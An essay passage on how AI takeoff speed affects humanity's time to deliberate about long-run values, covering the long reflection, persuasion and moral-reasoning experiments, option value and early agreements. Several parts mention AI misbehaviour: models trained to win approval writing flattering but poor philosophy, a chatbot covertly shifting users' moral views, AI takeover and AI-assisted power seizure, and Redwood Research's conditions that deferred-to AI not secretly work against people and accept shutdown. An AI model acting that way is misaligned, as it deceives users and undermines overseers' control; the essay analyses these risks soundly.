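A slow takeoff leaves more years between the first useful AI advice on values and the point when large choices become hard to undo. Premise 3 is that AI help will let people answer value questions better than they can now, and premise 4 is that those in power will use the help and act on the results. Extra time makes both premises more likely to hold but doesn't guarantee them. For example, governments have had decades of good advice about climate change and have often not acted on it.

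### The long reflection and its critics

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) sets out the most patient plan for using such time. Humanity would first reach "existential security", where the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and will stay low. People would then take as long as they needed to work out what a good future would contain, a stage Ord calls the long reflection. They would take irreversible steps, such as settling the galaxy, only after that. MacAskill recommends a similar period in *What We Owe the Future*.

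In a discussion with Wei Dai under Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord said he wants the process to continue the way people have improved their moral views over the last three thousand years, rather than be run by a committee of philosophers. Those improvements came through a messy mixture of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society, often when hardly anyone had the freedom to think about such things. He would be wary of giving the process a formal structure that might trap it. Ideally it would last thousands of years. He calculates an upper limit of millions of years, after which humanity would start to lose an appreciable fraction of the future to the delay.

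Robin Hanson worried that MacAskill's version would require somebody with enough power to hold everyone else back. Ord replies that critics such as Hanson attack a straw man, a ban on all new technology until people have proved it safe or finished reflecting. He and MacAskill want to delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, and to adopt each technology once people have found a low-risk version. This narrower plan would be much easier to live under, but it still needs an enforcer, because a single country could break it. Ordinary changes also accumulate. Any single drug, law or app can be reversed, but after three centuries of them nobody could restore the world in which the reflection began.

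Dai objects that the word "reflection" suggests people mainly lack time to think. He believes they have deeper flaws and lists eight that look hard to fix even with AI assistance. For example, people are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy and don't notice how bad they are. They go astray by following plausible philosophical arguments, as they did with Objectivism and dialectical materialism. They also don't understand what philosophy is well enough to know how to get better at it. Dai would like humanity to go through a "Long Self-Correction" before it builds anything as powerful as superintelligence, though he accepts that this might fail. He has hope because people have, somewhat mysteriously, made progress on these flaws over a very long time.

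Ord largely agrees and sees the two ideas as parts of the same project, although he isn't sure how to turn "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. He and Dai disagree about the order, because Ord wants humanity to deal with current dangers and build good defences against future ones before it deliberates. Dai doubts that security can come first, because a flawed humanity might make an irreversible mistake or end its deliberation early out of overconfidence. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. That is plausible if moral change continues at its historical pace, but less so if AI can change many people's minds in an afternoon.

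Both men rely on past moral progress continuing, but one reader of Dai's essay offered a less encouraging explanation for that progress. In this reader's view, rich people no longer need slaves because machines and paid servants do the work, and public figures behave better because cameras follow them. Most people say they oppose cruelty to animals but still pay for it. If this is right, moral progress came largely from changes in technology and incentives, and a thousand years of reflection under constant conditions might produce very little. The explanation can't be complete, since campaigners against slavery persuaded people who still profited from it, but it gives a reason to doubt that time alone will produce more progress.

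### Whether the reflection comes before superintelligence

People have meant different things by the long reflection. Dai's earlier essay on philosophical difficulty placed it after the arrival of AI, and other writers have imagined fast AI systems doing most of the thinking, perhaps within weeks. When Dai asked about this, Ord answered that he had always pictured the reflection happening before superintelligence and believed MacAskill had too. Ord considered building superintelligence a great risk in itself, and one that nobody would have to take in a well-run world. People would instead use narrower, safer tools such as Wikipedia, theorem provers and Mathematica.

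A ten-year takeoff is slow by most current standards, but it is far too short for Ord's version of the reflection, which should last thousands of years. Ord's plan therefore requires people to halt the development of superintelligence altogether. Anyone who hopes to deliberate during the takeoff needs a much faster process, with AI doing a large share of the work.

### How long the deliberation window must be

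The deliberation window is the time between AI becoming useful on value questions and the answers becoming hard to change. To see whether a given window is long enough, it helps to separate the work that AI can speed up from the time that people need regardless. The elapsed time is

T = H + A/s

where H is the human time that nothing can speed up, A is the remaining work, measured in years at the unaided human pace, and s is how many times faster AI makes that work.

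Suppose H is 5 years and A is 100 years. These numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves and aren't a forecast.

| AI speed-up (s) | Elapsed time (T) | Fits a ten-year window? | Fits a two-year window? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 105 years | No | No |
| 10 | 15 years | No | No |
| 50 | 7 years | Yes | No |
| 500 | 5.2 years | Yes | No |
| Unlimited | 5 years | Yes | No |

With a fifty-fold speed-up, the process takes seven years, so a ten-year window is enough. A two-year window is too short however large the speed-up, because the human part alone takes five years. The formula assumes that the human part and the AI part happen one after the other. Even if they overlapped completely, the process would still take five years.

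*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies similar reasoning to the moment when people hand safety work over to AI. Waiting for an AI that works 500 times as fast as people, instead of 20 times, would save little time if people first needed several months to make the handover safe, because those months would be the bottleneck in both cases.

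H includes the time needed for elections, treaties, trust and persuasion. Most democracies hold elections every four or five years. Treaties have to be negotiated and then ratified by parliaments, and even Intelsat's permanent agreements, which covered only communications satellites, took four years. Trust depends on a track record, which can take years to build. Persuasion is slow when it concerns something a person has lived by. Someone might read a summary of a thousand AI-written arguments about religion in one evening and need years to decide what to do about them. If an answer becomes acceptable only when a new generation takes over, as Max Planck thought happened in science, H is more like 25 years, and even a ten-year window is much too short.

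Much of the disagreement about the length of the long reflection is about how much of it must happen at human speed and how much AI can speed up. If it needs 5,000 years of thinking and AI can do all of that 500 times as fast, it takes ten years. If even a tenth of those years consists of people living with new ideas and arguing about them, it takes more than five centuries. People who suggest it could take weeks must think that almost none of it has to happen at human speed.

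The length of the window also depends on when AI starts giving good advice about values. Suppose people have ten years before the important choices become hard to change, but AI gives poor advice about values for the first four. The window is then six years, too short for the seven-year process. A fast takeoff could in principle have a longer window than a slow one if AI became good at philosophy well before it became powerful in other ways, so the likely order of those two events matters as much as the speed of takeoff.

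### Why good advice on values may come late

AI has improved quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer. For example, a program either passes its tests or fails them, and developers can train a model on enormous numbers of such results. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) is about "conceptual questions", where such checking is impossible. These questions, which include most of ethics, have no known right answer and no accepted method for finding one. People can make progress on them only by considering and debating arguments.

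Developers could ask people to grade the AI's philosophy, but Dai's list of flaws suggests that people would be poor graders, because they are easily taken in by clever arguments and overrate their own competence. A model trained to win their approval might learn to write philosophy that people like, whether or not it is good, and people would have no reliable way to tell the difference.

The same difficulty arises within AI safety. Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought distinguishes empirical alignment research (designing and running experiments) from conceptual alignment research (using theory and judgement to understand what developers should aim for and how to achieve it). He treats making a particular system more aligned as a separate kind of work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks people can evaluate empirical research much as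 they evaluate ordinary science. They mostly have to evaluate conceptual research by thinking about it and seeing whether it seems right, which is a weaker test. He suggests automating the checkable research first and using the results to help automate the rest.

This plan could help with values up to a point. Experiments might show whether a model flatters its users, or whether it changes its moral verdict when someone rewords the question. But no experiment can measure the threshold *c* in a critical-level theory, so even very good empirical research would leave the central disagreement in population ethics unresolved.

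Cooper and colleagues offer a more promising answer, which is that people can often judge an argument even when they can't judge its conclusion. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob objects that it breaks down when utilities are infinite. If Alice had said that she was considering only finite cases, utilitarians and their critics could agree that Bob's objection misses her point. Developers could therefore train and test AI on the quality of individual arguments without deciding which moral theory is true. People would still make mistakes in grading, but only on smaller questions, where they agree more often.

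Redwood Research describes what an AI would need before people could safely let it manage the risks of takeoff for them. It must not secretly work against them, and it must accept correction and shutdown through an official channel. It also needs judgement comparable to that of the best human experts on messy questions where feedback is poor or absent, and it must keep these qualities through the equivalent of decades of work. Redwood expects ordinary commercial pressure to fix faults that show up quickly, so the remaining faults would mostly be in work that nobody can easily check, such as philosophy.

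Redwood Research wants people to make the decisions about long-run values themselves, including how to govern the Earth and use the resources of space, while AI keeps everyone safe in the meantime. The essay puts the chance of success above 90% if the first AIs are good enough and have about a month's lead over outside dangers. Meeting those conditions is the harder part. Testing an AI's judgement on work that people can't check would probably be "a huge mess" in a few months and much easier in a few years, which is a strong argument for a slow takeoff.

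The essay also presents disagreement among AI safety researchers as a fairly minor concern. According to the essay, evidence will probably settle many of their disputes, and an AI with the judgement of any of several thoughtful researchers who disagree would do reasonably well. This is much less reassuring about value questions, because evidence settles few of them.

### Experiments on persuasion

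Recent experiments show that AI can change what people think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI arguing for it, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

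| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 14 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. For the coached round, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written in their place. In another experiment, the AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, while the fundraisers increased it by about 7 pence.

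The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per message to the debaters' 54 and replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of its persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had made things up.

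These experiments are a warning for anyone hoping that AI will improve people's values. They show that feeling convinced, or feeling that one has learned a lot, is poor evidence that one's view has improved. Participants couldn't pick out false claims about British policy, which can be looked up, and a bad argument about the moral status of digital minds would be harder to catch because it can't be checked that way. The AI had instructions to argue for a fixed side, so the experiments didn't test how good an adviser it would be to someone who asked for help in thinking.

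Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. So a single conversation doesn't do much to shorten H. It may produce agreement in a quarter of an hour, but a treaty or constitution needs support that lasts for years. Repeated conversations might have a more durable effect, but the experiments didn't test them.

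*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) makes a stronger claim about durability in its title. The researchers told a chatbot to present itself as a neutral ethics coach and discuss an immoral act with someone who had rated the act from 1 to 9. They instructed it to push ratings below 5 up and ratings above 5 down, without saying so. Because the direction depended only on the starting rating, a changed rating is no evidence that the person's new view was better. The study suggests how a company or government could change people's moral views while appearing only to help them reflect.

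### Experiments on moral and philosophical judgement

Evidence that AI can judge well is harder to collect. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) draws on a distinction between moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, and moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. Researchers can observe performance directly, but to assess competence they have to rely partly on the reasons a model gives, and good reasons are hard to tell from skilful excuses.

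A July 2026 study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gives some idea of AI's judgement on open-ended work. AI agents attempted the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers, and the researchers who had written those papers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. The other thought the experiments were bizarre and that the agent seemed to have chosen its methods after seeing the results. Two papers are a very small sample, but the agents went wrong in deciding what was worth testing and what the results meant. Philosophy needs that kind of skill most, and the agents fell short even in a field with plenty of feedback.

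Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are more optimistic. They re-examined a test in which philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis of each moral dilemma should cover. AI models answering in ordinary prose had covered only about 60 to 75% of these points. Zhu and Lazar argued that this was unfair, since a good essay doesn't mention everything, and asked the models to write their own lists for 100 of the dilemmas. The lists from three leading models contained 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. In a further comparison with eleven models, points that only the models raised outnumbered points that only the philosophers raised by more than two to one.

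This is good evidence that AI models know what is relevant to a moral problem, but weaker evidence that they can weigh the considerations. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, listed 86% of the philosophers' points, more than the far more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the two wrote ordinary answers instead, LLaMA scored 54% and Gemini 72%. Making a list apparently takes little ability beyond wide reading. Zhu and Lazar recognise that listing considerations and organising them into a sound answer are different skills. They also cite a finding that irrelevant emotional details can shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

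An assistant that reliably lists considerations would still be useful to someone deliberating. A legislator who had overlooked the interests of future people, or of copied minds, could learn about the omission within seconds, but would have to weigh the considerations without the assistant.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compares what 13 models chose in moral dilemmas with how they explained the choice. The researchers graded both on a scale of moral development that ranks appeals to general principles above appeals to reward or punishment. Some models gave high-ranking justifications for low-ranking choices. All of them reasoned in almost the same way from one dilemma to the next, which people don't do. A mismatch between choice and explanation is a problem whether or not principled reasons are always better, because people would rely on the explanation to decide whether to accept the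 choice.

Cooper and colleagues tested philosophical judgement most directly. They collected 951 critiques of arguments about ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind and other subjects, and rated each one by hand. They asked AI models to rate the same critiques and measured how often the models ranked a pair in the wrong order, giving larger mistakes more weight. GPT-5, the best model they tested, had an error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing.

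One example of the mistakes involves an argument that claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia thinks Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that Aunt Dahlia is never wrong. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One weak critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only states what Aunt Dahlia believes, so one can accept it without accepting any moral claim. The second premise is a better target because it implies that Bertie ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks he ought to do. Three human raters gave the weak critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent.

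More capable models generally did better, so those released since 2025 would probably score higher. Longer reasoning before answering made little difference, and sometimes made the ratings worse. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophical questions. If they are right, AI's philosophical judgement could fall behind its other abilities during takeoff, and AI would not be much help with deliberation until late in the process.

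The test has its own weaknesses. One person supplied about two-thirds of the ratings, and the good and bad critiques differ in style, so a model might score well by recognising who wrote them. The test also measures agreement with human experts, so it could help a model catch up with them. But if an AI became a better philosopher than the experts, the test would count its correct ratings as errors whenever they differed from the experts' ratings.

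### Agreement is a different goal from judgement

In 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a political question. The AI drafted statements that the whole group might accept, the members ranked and criticised them, and the AI revised the winning draft. Across more than 5,000 participants in Britain, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators more often than not, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards.

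A tool like this could reduce H considerably. Drafting a text that a hundred delegations can sign takes months, and much of that time is spent finding out what each would accept. But a group can agree on something false or cruel. A mediator in 1700 could have found wording on slavery that satisfied every slave owner in the room without consulting any slaves. Many of those with the most at stake in population ethics and digital minds don't exist yet, so they can't join the group.

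None of these experiments followed people who spent months using AI to think about a value question, which is what premise 3 is about. Researchers couldn't simply mark the final answers right or wrong, but they could check whether people can state the best objection to their new view, or whether they still hold it after a long conversation with an AI that argues for the opposite. Until someone runs such a study, the case for premise 3 rests mostly on AI's usefulness in listing considerations and drafting compromises, and on the expectation that its judgement will improve.

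### Competition for the time

Even with excellent advice and a ten-year window, people might spend the decade competing. Christiano's 2021 essay *Decoupling deliberation from competition* discusses this problem, using "deliberation" to include learning about the world, talking to one another and working out what one wants, and "competition" to include making money, winning elections and fighting wars. He fears that competition shapes people to be good at winning, and that the two become entangled, so that a group which stops to think loses influence to one that doesn't. He hopes people could let trustworthy AI compete on their behalf, as in his argument for narrow alignment, and deliberate at their own pace.

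This would work for a group whose AI could compete with others, but it wouldn't protect the group's thinking from other people's persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if everyone has access to the most persuasive systems, the developers who control them gain power, because they can decide which positions the systems argue for. More hopefully, they note that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with rich ones, and that some of the AI models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders did. A person who wanted to deliberate in peace might still need an AI to screen what reached them, and would then depend heavily on that AI's judgement.

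Officials are likely to adopt AI advice slowly and unevenly. A ministry has to buy a system, clear it for confidential papers and decide who is responsible if the advice is bad, and it has no commercial pressure to hurry. If these steps took three years, they would add three years to H. Yet Stefan Torges, in a paper summarised by Forethought, expects governments to deploy frontier AI in the military, intelligence, surveillance and policing, where their powers are already least checked. AI could therefore help a government hold on to power well before anyone in that government used it to think about what that power should be used for.

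Dai also raises a problem about motives. He thinks that much of moral life is a contest for status, and that in most places people actively look down on careful philosophy. One reader replied that status is also what gets most people to do anything useful, and that a society which gave its highest honours to abstract thought might get little done. Both points could be true. The leaders who matter for premise 4 have usually won a contest for status, and few did so by changing their minds in public.

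### Whether people would reach the same answers

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against relying on long reflection to bring people to agreement, as supporters of waiting sometimes do. If there are no objective moral truths, people who start from different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. If there are, some people may still not care enough to act on them. People may also agree less today than they seem to. For example, a totalist and a believer in person-affecting views both want to cure malaria, and they would discover how much they disagree only when they had to decide how to divide galaxies.

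MacAskill and Moorhouse see more hope in compromise. If one group cares mainly about the Milky Way and another wants as many happy lives as possible anywhere, the first could trade its claim to distant galaxies for a larger share nearby, and both would be better off. Deliberation would then have less to achieve, since people would need to understand their own values well enough to bargain but wouldn't have to hold the same ones. Compromise also requires contracts that everyone can trust and some protection against threats, because a group might otherwise gain more by threatening to create what others hate. Such rules take years to build and belong mostly in H.

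### Small steps and many independent groups

Optimists reply that people don't need to work out the right values in advance. In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, one reader compares someone judging an unfamiliar future to a teenager who is sure they want to be a doctor, trains for ten years and hates the job within a month. On this view, people learn what they value by trying things, so society should move forward a little, see what happens and discuss what to do next. Another reader adds that correction should happen by default as long as errors stay small and slow enough for people to live through them.

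A slow takeoff helps this method more than it helps armchair philosophy. Suppose the harm from a bad rule about AI companions takes three years to become obvious. Ten years would allow three attempts at the rule, but two years would be too short to learn from even one. Correction can also start before AI is good at philosophy, because it depends on people noticing problems in their own lives.

Having many groups also helps, since they have different blind spots. If each of ten countries has an independent 30% chance of recognising a particular moral mistake, there is about a 97% chance that at least one of them will. The others can then learn from it. If all ten rely on the same AI model for advice, and the model shares the mistake, that chance could fall towards 30%. The reader who proposed moving in small steps had the same concern, that a few very prolific AI systems with similar opinions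 would come to dominate the conversation. Countries could guard against this by using models from different developers, though this would help less if those developers trained on much the same data.

Trial and error also requires trials that people can reverse. A city can give AI systems some legal protection for five years and then repeal it, but self-copying probes sent to other galaxies would be out of reach before the results came in.

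## Which decisions can wait and which work cannot

According to premise 5, work that people do now would add little to what they and their AI systems will do later. This claim needs its own defence even if the decisions themselves should wait. Economists worked out half a century ago when it is better to wait before making an irreversible choice, and their answer helps distinguish postponing a decision from postponing research on it.

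### What it is worth to wait

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Henry the same year introduced the idea that waiting can have a value of its own. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the expected value of acting with the expected value of never acting. It leaves out the possibility of waiting, learning something and then choosing. Economists call the expected gain from doing this quasi-option value. A closely related quantity in finance is called option value.

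*Quasi-option value*, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, explains the idea with the example of a forest that a government could keep or clear for farming. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it turns out to hold something valuable, such as useful genetic information, and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for one period and then clearing it is worth 140. To complete the example, suppose the two outcomes are equally likely and clearing the forest immediately is worth 200. Keeping it permanently is worth 190 on average, so clearing it looks better if those are the only two choices. But a government that waits one period can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't, which is worth 230 on average. The option value is the 30 gained by waiting instead of clearing immediately.

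All of that gain comes from learning. If the government knew no more next year than it does today, waiting would be worth at most 190, and it would do better to clear the forest at once. The gain also depends on the forest surviving until then. If there were a one in five chance that somebody else would clear it first and leave the government with nothing, waiting would be worth only 184.

Competition makes waiting riskier. A company that owns the only building site in town can wait to see whether demand grows, but one whose rivals can build next door may lose customers while it waits. Grenadier (2002) modelled investment by competing firms and found that competition "drastically erodes the value of the option to wait".

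The case for waiting also depends on how people learn. In *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Fisher and Michael Hanemann point out that Fisher's earlier paper with Arrow assumed "independent learning", where information arrives with time whatever anyone decides. This assumption fits population ethics fairly well, since philosophers can keep thinking about it without anyone settling other planets. It fits legal rights for AI systems badly, because nobody can learn how such a right works in practice until a country grants one. A small, reversible trial may therefore teach people more than waiting would.

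### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the reasoning works. There is a 20% chance that events force some long-run value choice early, before AI can help much. In that case, research now raises the chance of an acceptable choice from 30% to 35%. If the choice comes later, research now raises that chance only from 70% to 71%, because most of the necessary work will be done with AI's help anyway.

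- Committing now, after the research: 0.35
- Waiting, with the research: 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.71 = 0.638
- Waiting, without the research: 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.620

The decision should wait, but the research still helps. More than half of the research's benefit (0.010 out of 0.018) comes from the early case, even though that case is a quarter as likely as the other.

A faster takeoff would probably raise the chance of an early choice. The other numbers stay the same here:

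| Chance of an early choice | Waiting, with research | Waiting, without research | Gain from research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.710 | 0.700 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.638 | 0.620 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 0.530 | 0.500 | 0.030 |
| 0.8 | 0.422 | 0.380 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.300 | 0.050 |

As an early choice becomes more likely, waiting becomes less valuable and research becomes more valuable. In this example, today's philosophy is therefore most useful when AI progress is rapid.

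In the table, waiting never does worse than committing now, but only on the assumption that a choice forced early would be as good as one made now. If a rival made that early choice instead, with only a 0.10 chance of an acceptable result, waiting would stop being better once the chance of an early choice passed about 59%. If a fast takeoff also left people less time to learn, reducing the chance that a later choice would be acceptable from 0.71 to 0.50, the threshold would fall to about 38%.

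So people should commit early under some conditions, and a fast takeoff with one dominant project might meet them. But the commitment would have to bind that project. A declaration in favour of totalism would achieve nothing if whoever controlled the first superintelligence could ignore it.

### Leaving everything to aligned superintelligence

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree that everything but alignment can be left to an aligned superintelligence, but they accept that some problems can wait. They see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology and ways of reshaping human preferences, which will probably come late in an intelligence explosion, though they would like a few people to develop expertise in them.

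The sceptic's best argument for waiting is that AI will later do far more work than people can do now. A hundred philosophers working for five years do 500 person-years of work. If 10,000 AI philosophers each worked twenty times as fast as a person, they would do the same amount in about 22 hours. If their work were just as good, and nobody had to decide anything before they started, having the hundred philosophers do the work now would save less than a day.

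This objection is sound wherever both conditions hold. In the worked example, complete swamping would mean that research added nothing to a later choice, leaving that chance at 0.70. The research would still add 0.010 overall, all of it from the early case. To show that the research is useless, the sceptic also has to show that the choice won't come early, and much of MacAskill and Moorhouse's reply gives reasons to think it might.

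Some challenges will probably arrive before AI that could help us handle them. AI that can badly distort public debate may appear before AI that people could trust to help govern it. A head of state or chief executive might also seize complete power using only moderately capable AI. Nobody else could then ask a later superintelligence to restore the balance, because the new ruler would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than an AI takeover, since AI could take over more easily with powerful people helping it.

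In other cases, the chance to influence a problem comes before the problem does. The norms countries are now setting for autonomous weapons could affect how many drones they build later. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of space by around 2027. The previous significant agreement had remained in force almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, so a clause that seems unimportant today could still apply during an intelligence explosion.

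Preparation can also take years for reasons unrelated to research. Whoever holds office during takeoff will have been elected or appointed beforehand, and may have no time to learn the background once it begins. Institutions may also fail to adopt the right answer when they have it. In his Forethought essay on improving the future, MacAskill gives the example of voting. Decades of research favour methods such as approval voting, where people mark every candidate they find acceptable, over the common rule where each person votes for one candidate and whoever gets the most votes wins. Yet he knows of hardly any major institution that has made much use of this research. A new method changes who wins, and the people who won under the old one have to approve it. A superintelligence that recommended approval voting would meet the same resistance.

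Finally, early work can make AI advice better and available sooner. Better data on what makes a philosophical argument good might bring forward useful AI advice by a few months, which could matter a great deal if the important decisions fell in those months. Governments could clear secure AI systems for confidential work and train staff to use them. In 2025, British and American civil servants in sensitive posts couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. MacAskill also suggests an independent agency that would rate AI models on whether they improve their users' judgement, including whether a model can detect when it is making up an explanation.

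Companies and governments will also decide who gets this advice. If only the leaders of one AI company had it, others would struggle to hold them to account. An adviser's character matters too, because an adviser that flatters a president will lead to different decisions from one that questions him.

These replies are more convincing for institutions, training and data than for theories. A later AI might produce a new argument about critical levels overnight, so the case for working on one now depends heavily on the chance that somebody will need it before then.

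### Bargains that people can make only before they know who wins

Waiting can also make some good agreements impossible. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Moorhouse argues that some of the most valuable bargains about the future work only while the parties are still uncertain how things will turn out, just as nobody will insure a house against a lightning strike that has already happened.

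His main example is an agreement between the United States and China to share future resources. Each country has 10 units of resources today and an even chance of getting far enough ahead to take almost everything. Without a deal, the winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. With a deal, each gets 5,000.

Moorhouse assumes that a country cares about proportional gains (logarithmic utility), so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth the same to the country as a guaranteed √(10,000 × 1) = 100 units, and the deal offers fifty times that.

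An even split becomes harder to agree on as the likely winner becomes clearer. If one country thought it had a 95% chance of winning, the gamble would be worth about 6,300 units to it (10,000^0.95), and it would refuse an even split. Moorhouse calculates that both countries would accept an even split only while each had a chance of winning between about 8% and 92%. The favourite might still accept a deal that gave it more than half, but once it had won, it would have no selfish reason to share at all.

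This depends heavily on how much each country fears losing. If a country valued every unit equally, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units, and the country would gain nothing from the deal. Moorhouse's assumption seems closer to how most governments think, since few would risk national ruin for an even chance of doubling an enormous fortune. But a leader who believed that history guaranteed victory would be hard to persuade.

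Enforcement is the bigger problem, because no higher authority can punish a country that breaks the deal. Moorhouse suggests that the two countries could grow in step and respond to small violations, that AI systems could bind each side to the terms, or that the countries could jointly build an AI-controlled force to police the agreement. These mechanisms would be nearly untested when the countries had to rely on them, and one side might build the decisive technology in secret. Moorhouse is more hopeful than not, but fairly unsure.

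A temporary agreement would be easier to sign, as the earlier proposals for expiry dates suggest. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. An expiry date has a serious drawback here, because whichever country was stronger at renewal could demand better terms, and both might race to be stronger.

Individuals could make similar bargains, even about ethics. One person might care much more about having resources if there turn out to be objective moral facts, while another might care equally either way. They could agree that a future AI model will consider the question on a set date, and that one will pay the other depending on its answer. Resources would then tend to go to the people most motivated to use them for moral reasons. However, the bargain depends on the AI having good philosophical judgement,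 and the evidence that it would is still weak.

The main danger is that people would give away too much before they understood what it was worth. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold them almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Moorhouse suggests limiting how much of their future resources people can commit, perhaps to 10%, and letting a later AI model cancel deals that were clearly unwise given what was knowable at the time. Deals could also settle only who owns resources and leave open how the owners may use them.

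That last restriction shows how an early agreement can leave the larger questions open. If two powers agree to share the galaxies, they settle who will take part in deciding what to do with them and leave the decision itself for later. Such an agreement might even be the best way to keep that decision open, since a single winner could settle it alone.

### What researchers can usefully do

Takeoff speed affects the kind of research worth doing as well as how much. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues this about alignment in his 2022 post *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect...* If takeoff is fast, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, so the few people already worried about it will do most of the research and have to solve the problem themselves.

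If takeoff is slow, many of the problems with powerful AI will also appear in weaker systems, and companies will put large teams to work on them. People who are worried today should then ask which parts of the problem those teams will neglect. Shlegeris once thought that most developers would never have come up with some well-known alignment proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other. He came to think that developers would try simple versions of them anyway.

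The same reasoning applies to values. If an AI companion manipulates its customers, they will complain, and in a slow takeoff the company or a regulator will probably do something about it. The AI may have no way to complain if its developer has trained it to deny having feelings. Nobody has much commercial reason to protect digital minds or future people, so researchers who expect a slow takeoff should pay more attention to their interests. Researchers who expect a fast takeoff need to produce something that busy officials could use as is, such as a draft treaty clause.

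Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that a slower takeoff gives institutions more warning and more AI labour, but that this helps most with problems nearly everyone would want to solve if they saw them coming. The paper ranks catastrophes such as pandemics first among these problems and the corruption of human values last. Some value questions could therefore remain neglected even with plenty of time.

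### Four questions compared

Four questions from earlier in the argument differ a great deal in how long they can wait.

| Question | What forces the choice | Whether people could reverse it | Preparation that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population ethics | Large-scale space settlement, or an AI with a fixed long-run goal | They could abandon a theory, but probably not what someone had built on it | Finding options that several theories support; better data on philosophical arguments |
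| Rights for digital minds | Companies creating minds that may matter morally | They could change most laws, but not undo past suffering | Research on legal rights; modest protections with review dates |
| Allocation of space | The first large claims, and treaties that set precedents for them | With difficulty inside the Solar System, and hardly at all beyond it | Clauses that require international consent; rules that start at an agreed trigger |
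| Wording of a model specification | Each new model | Yes, but changes may get harder over time | Tested alternatives; attention to new uses of AI |

Population ethics can wait the longest, because nobody needs to choose between totalism and a critical-level theory until somebody is ready to fill a galaxy. The most useful work now may be to look for futures that several theories support, in case the choice comes early. In the earlier example, totalism favoured 200 billion people with a welfare of 1, while a critical-level theory with a threshold of 5 favoured a billion people with a welfare of 100. A future with 50 billion people at a welfare of 20 would score 1,000 billion under totalism and 750 billion under the critical-level theory, so both would rank it above the other two. Such a future might not be feasible, but developers in a hurry would be better off knowing about options like this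 than having to choose between the theories.

Rights for digital minds can't wait in the same way, because AI systems remain property in the meantime, and the longer people benefit from owning them, the less they will want to change that. Granting full political rights could be just as hard to undo. If every copy had a vote, one AI that doubled its number of copies each week could outvote 100 million people after 27 weeks.

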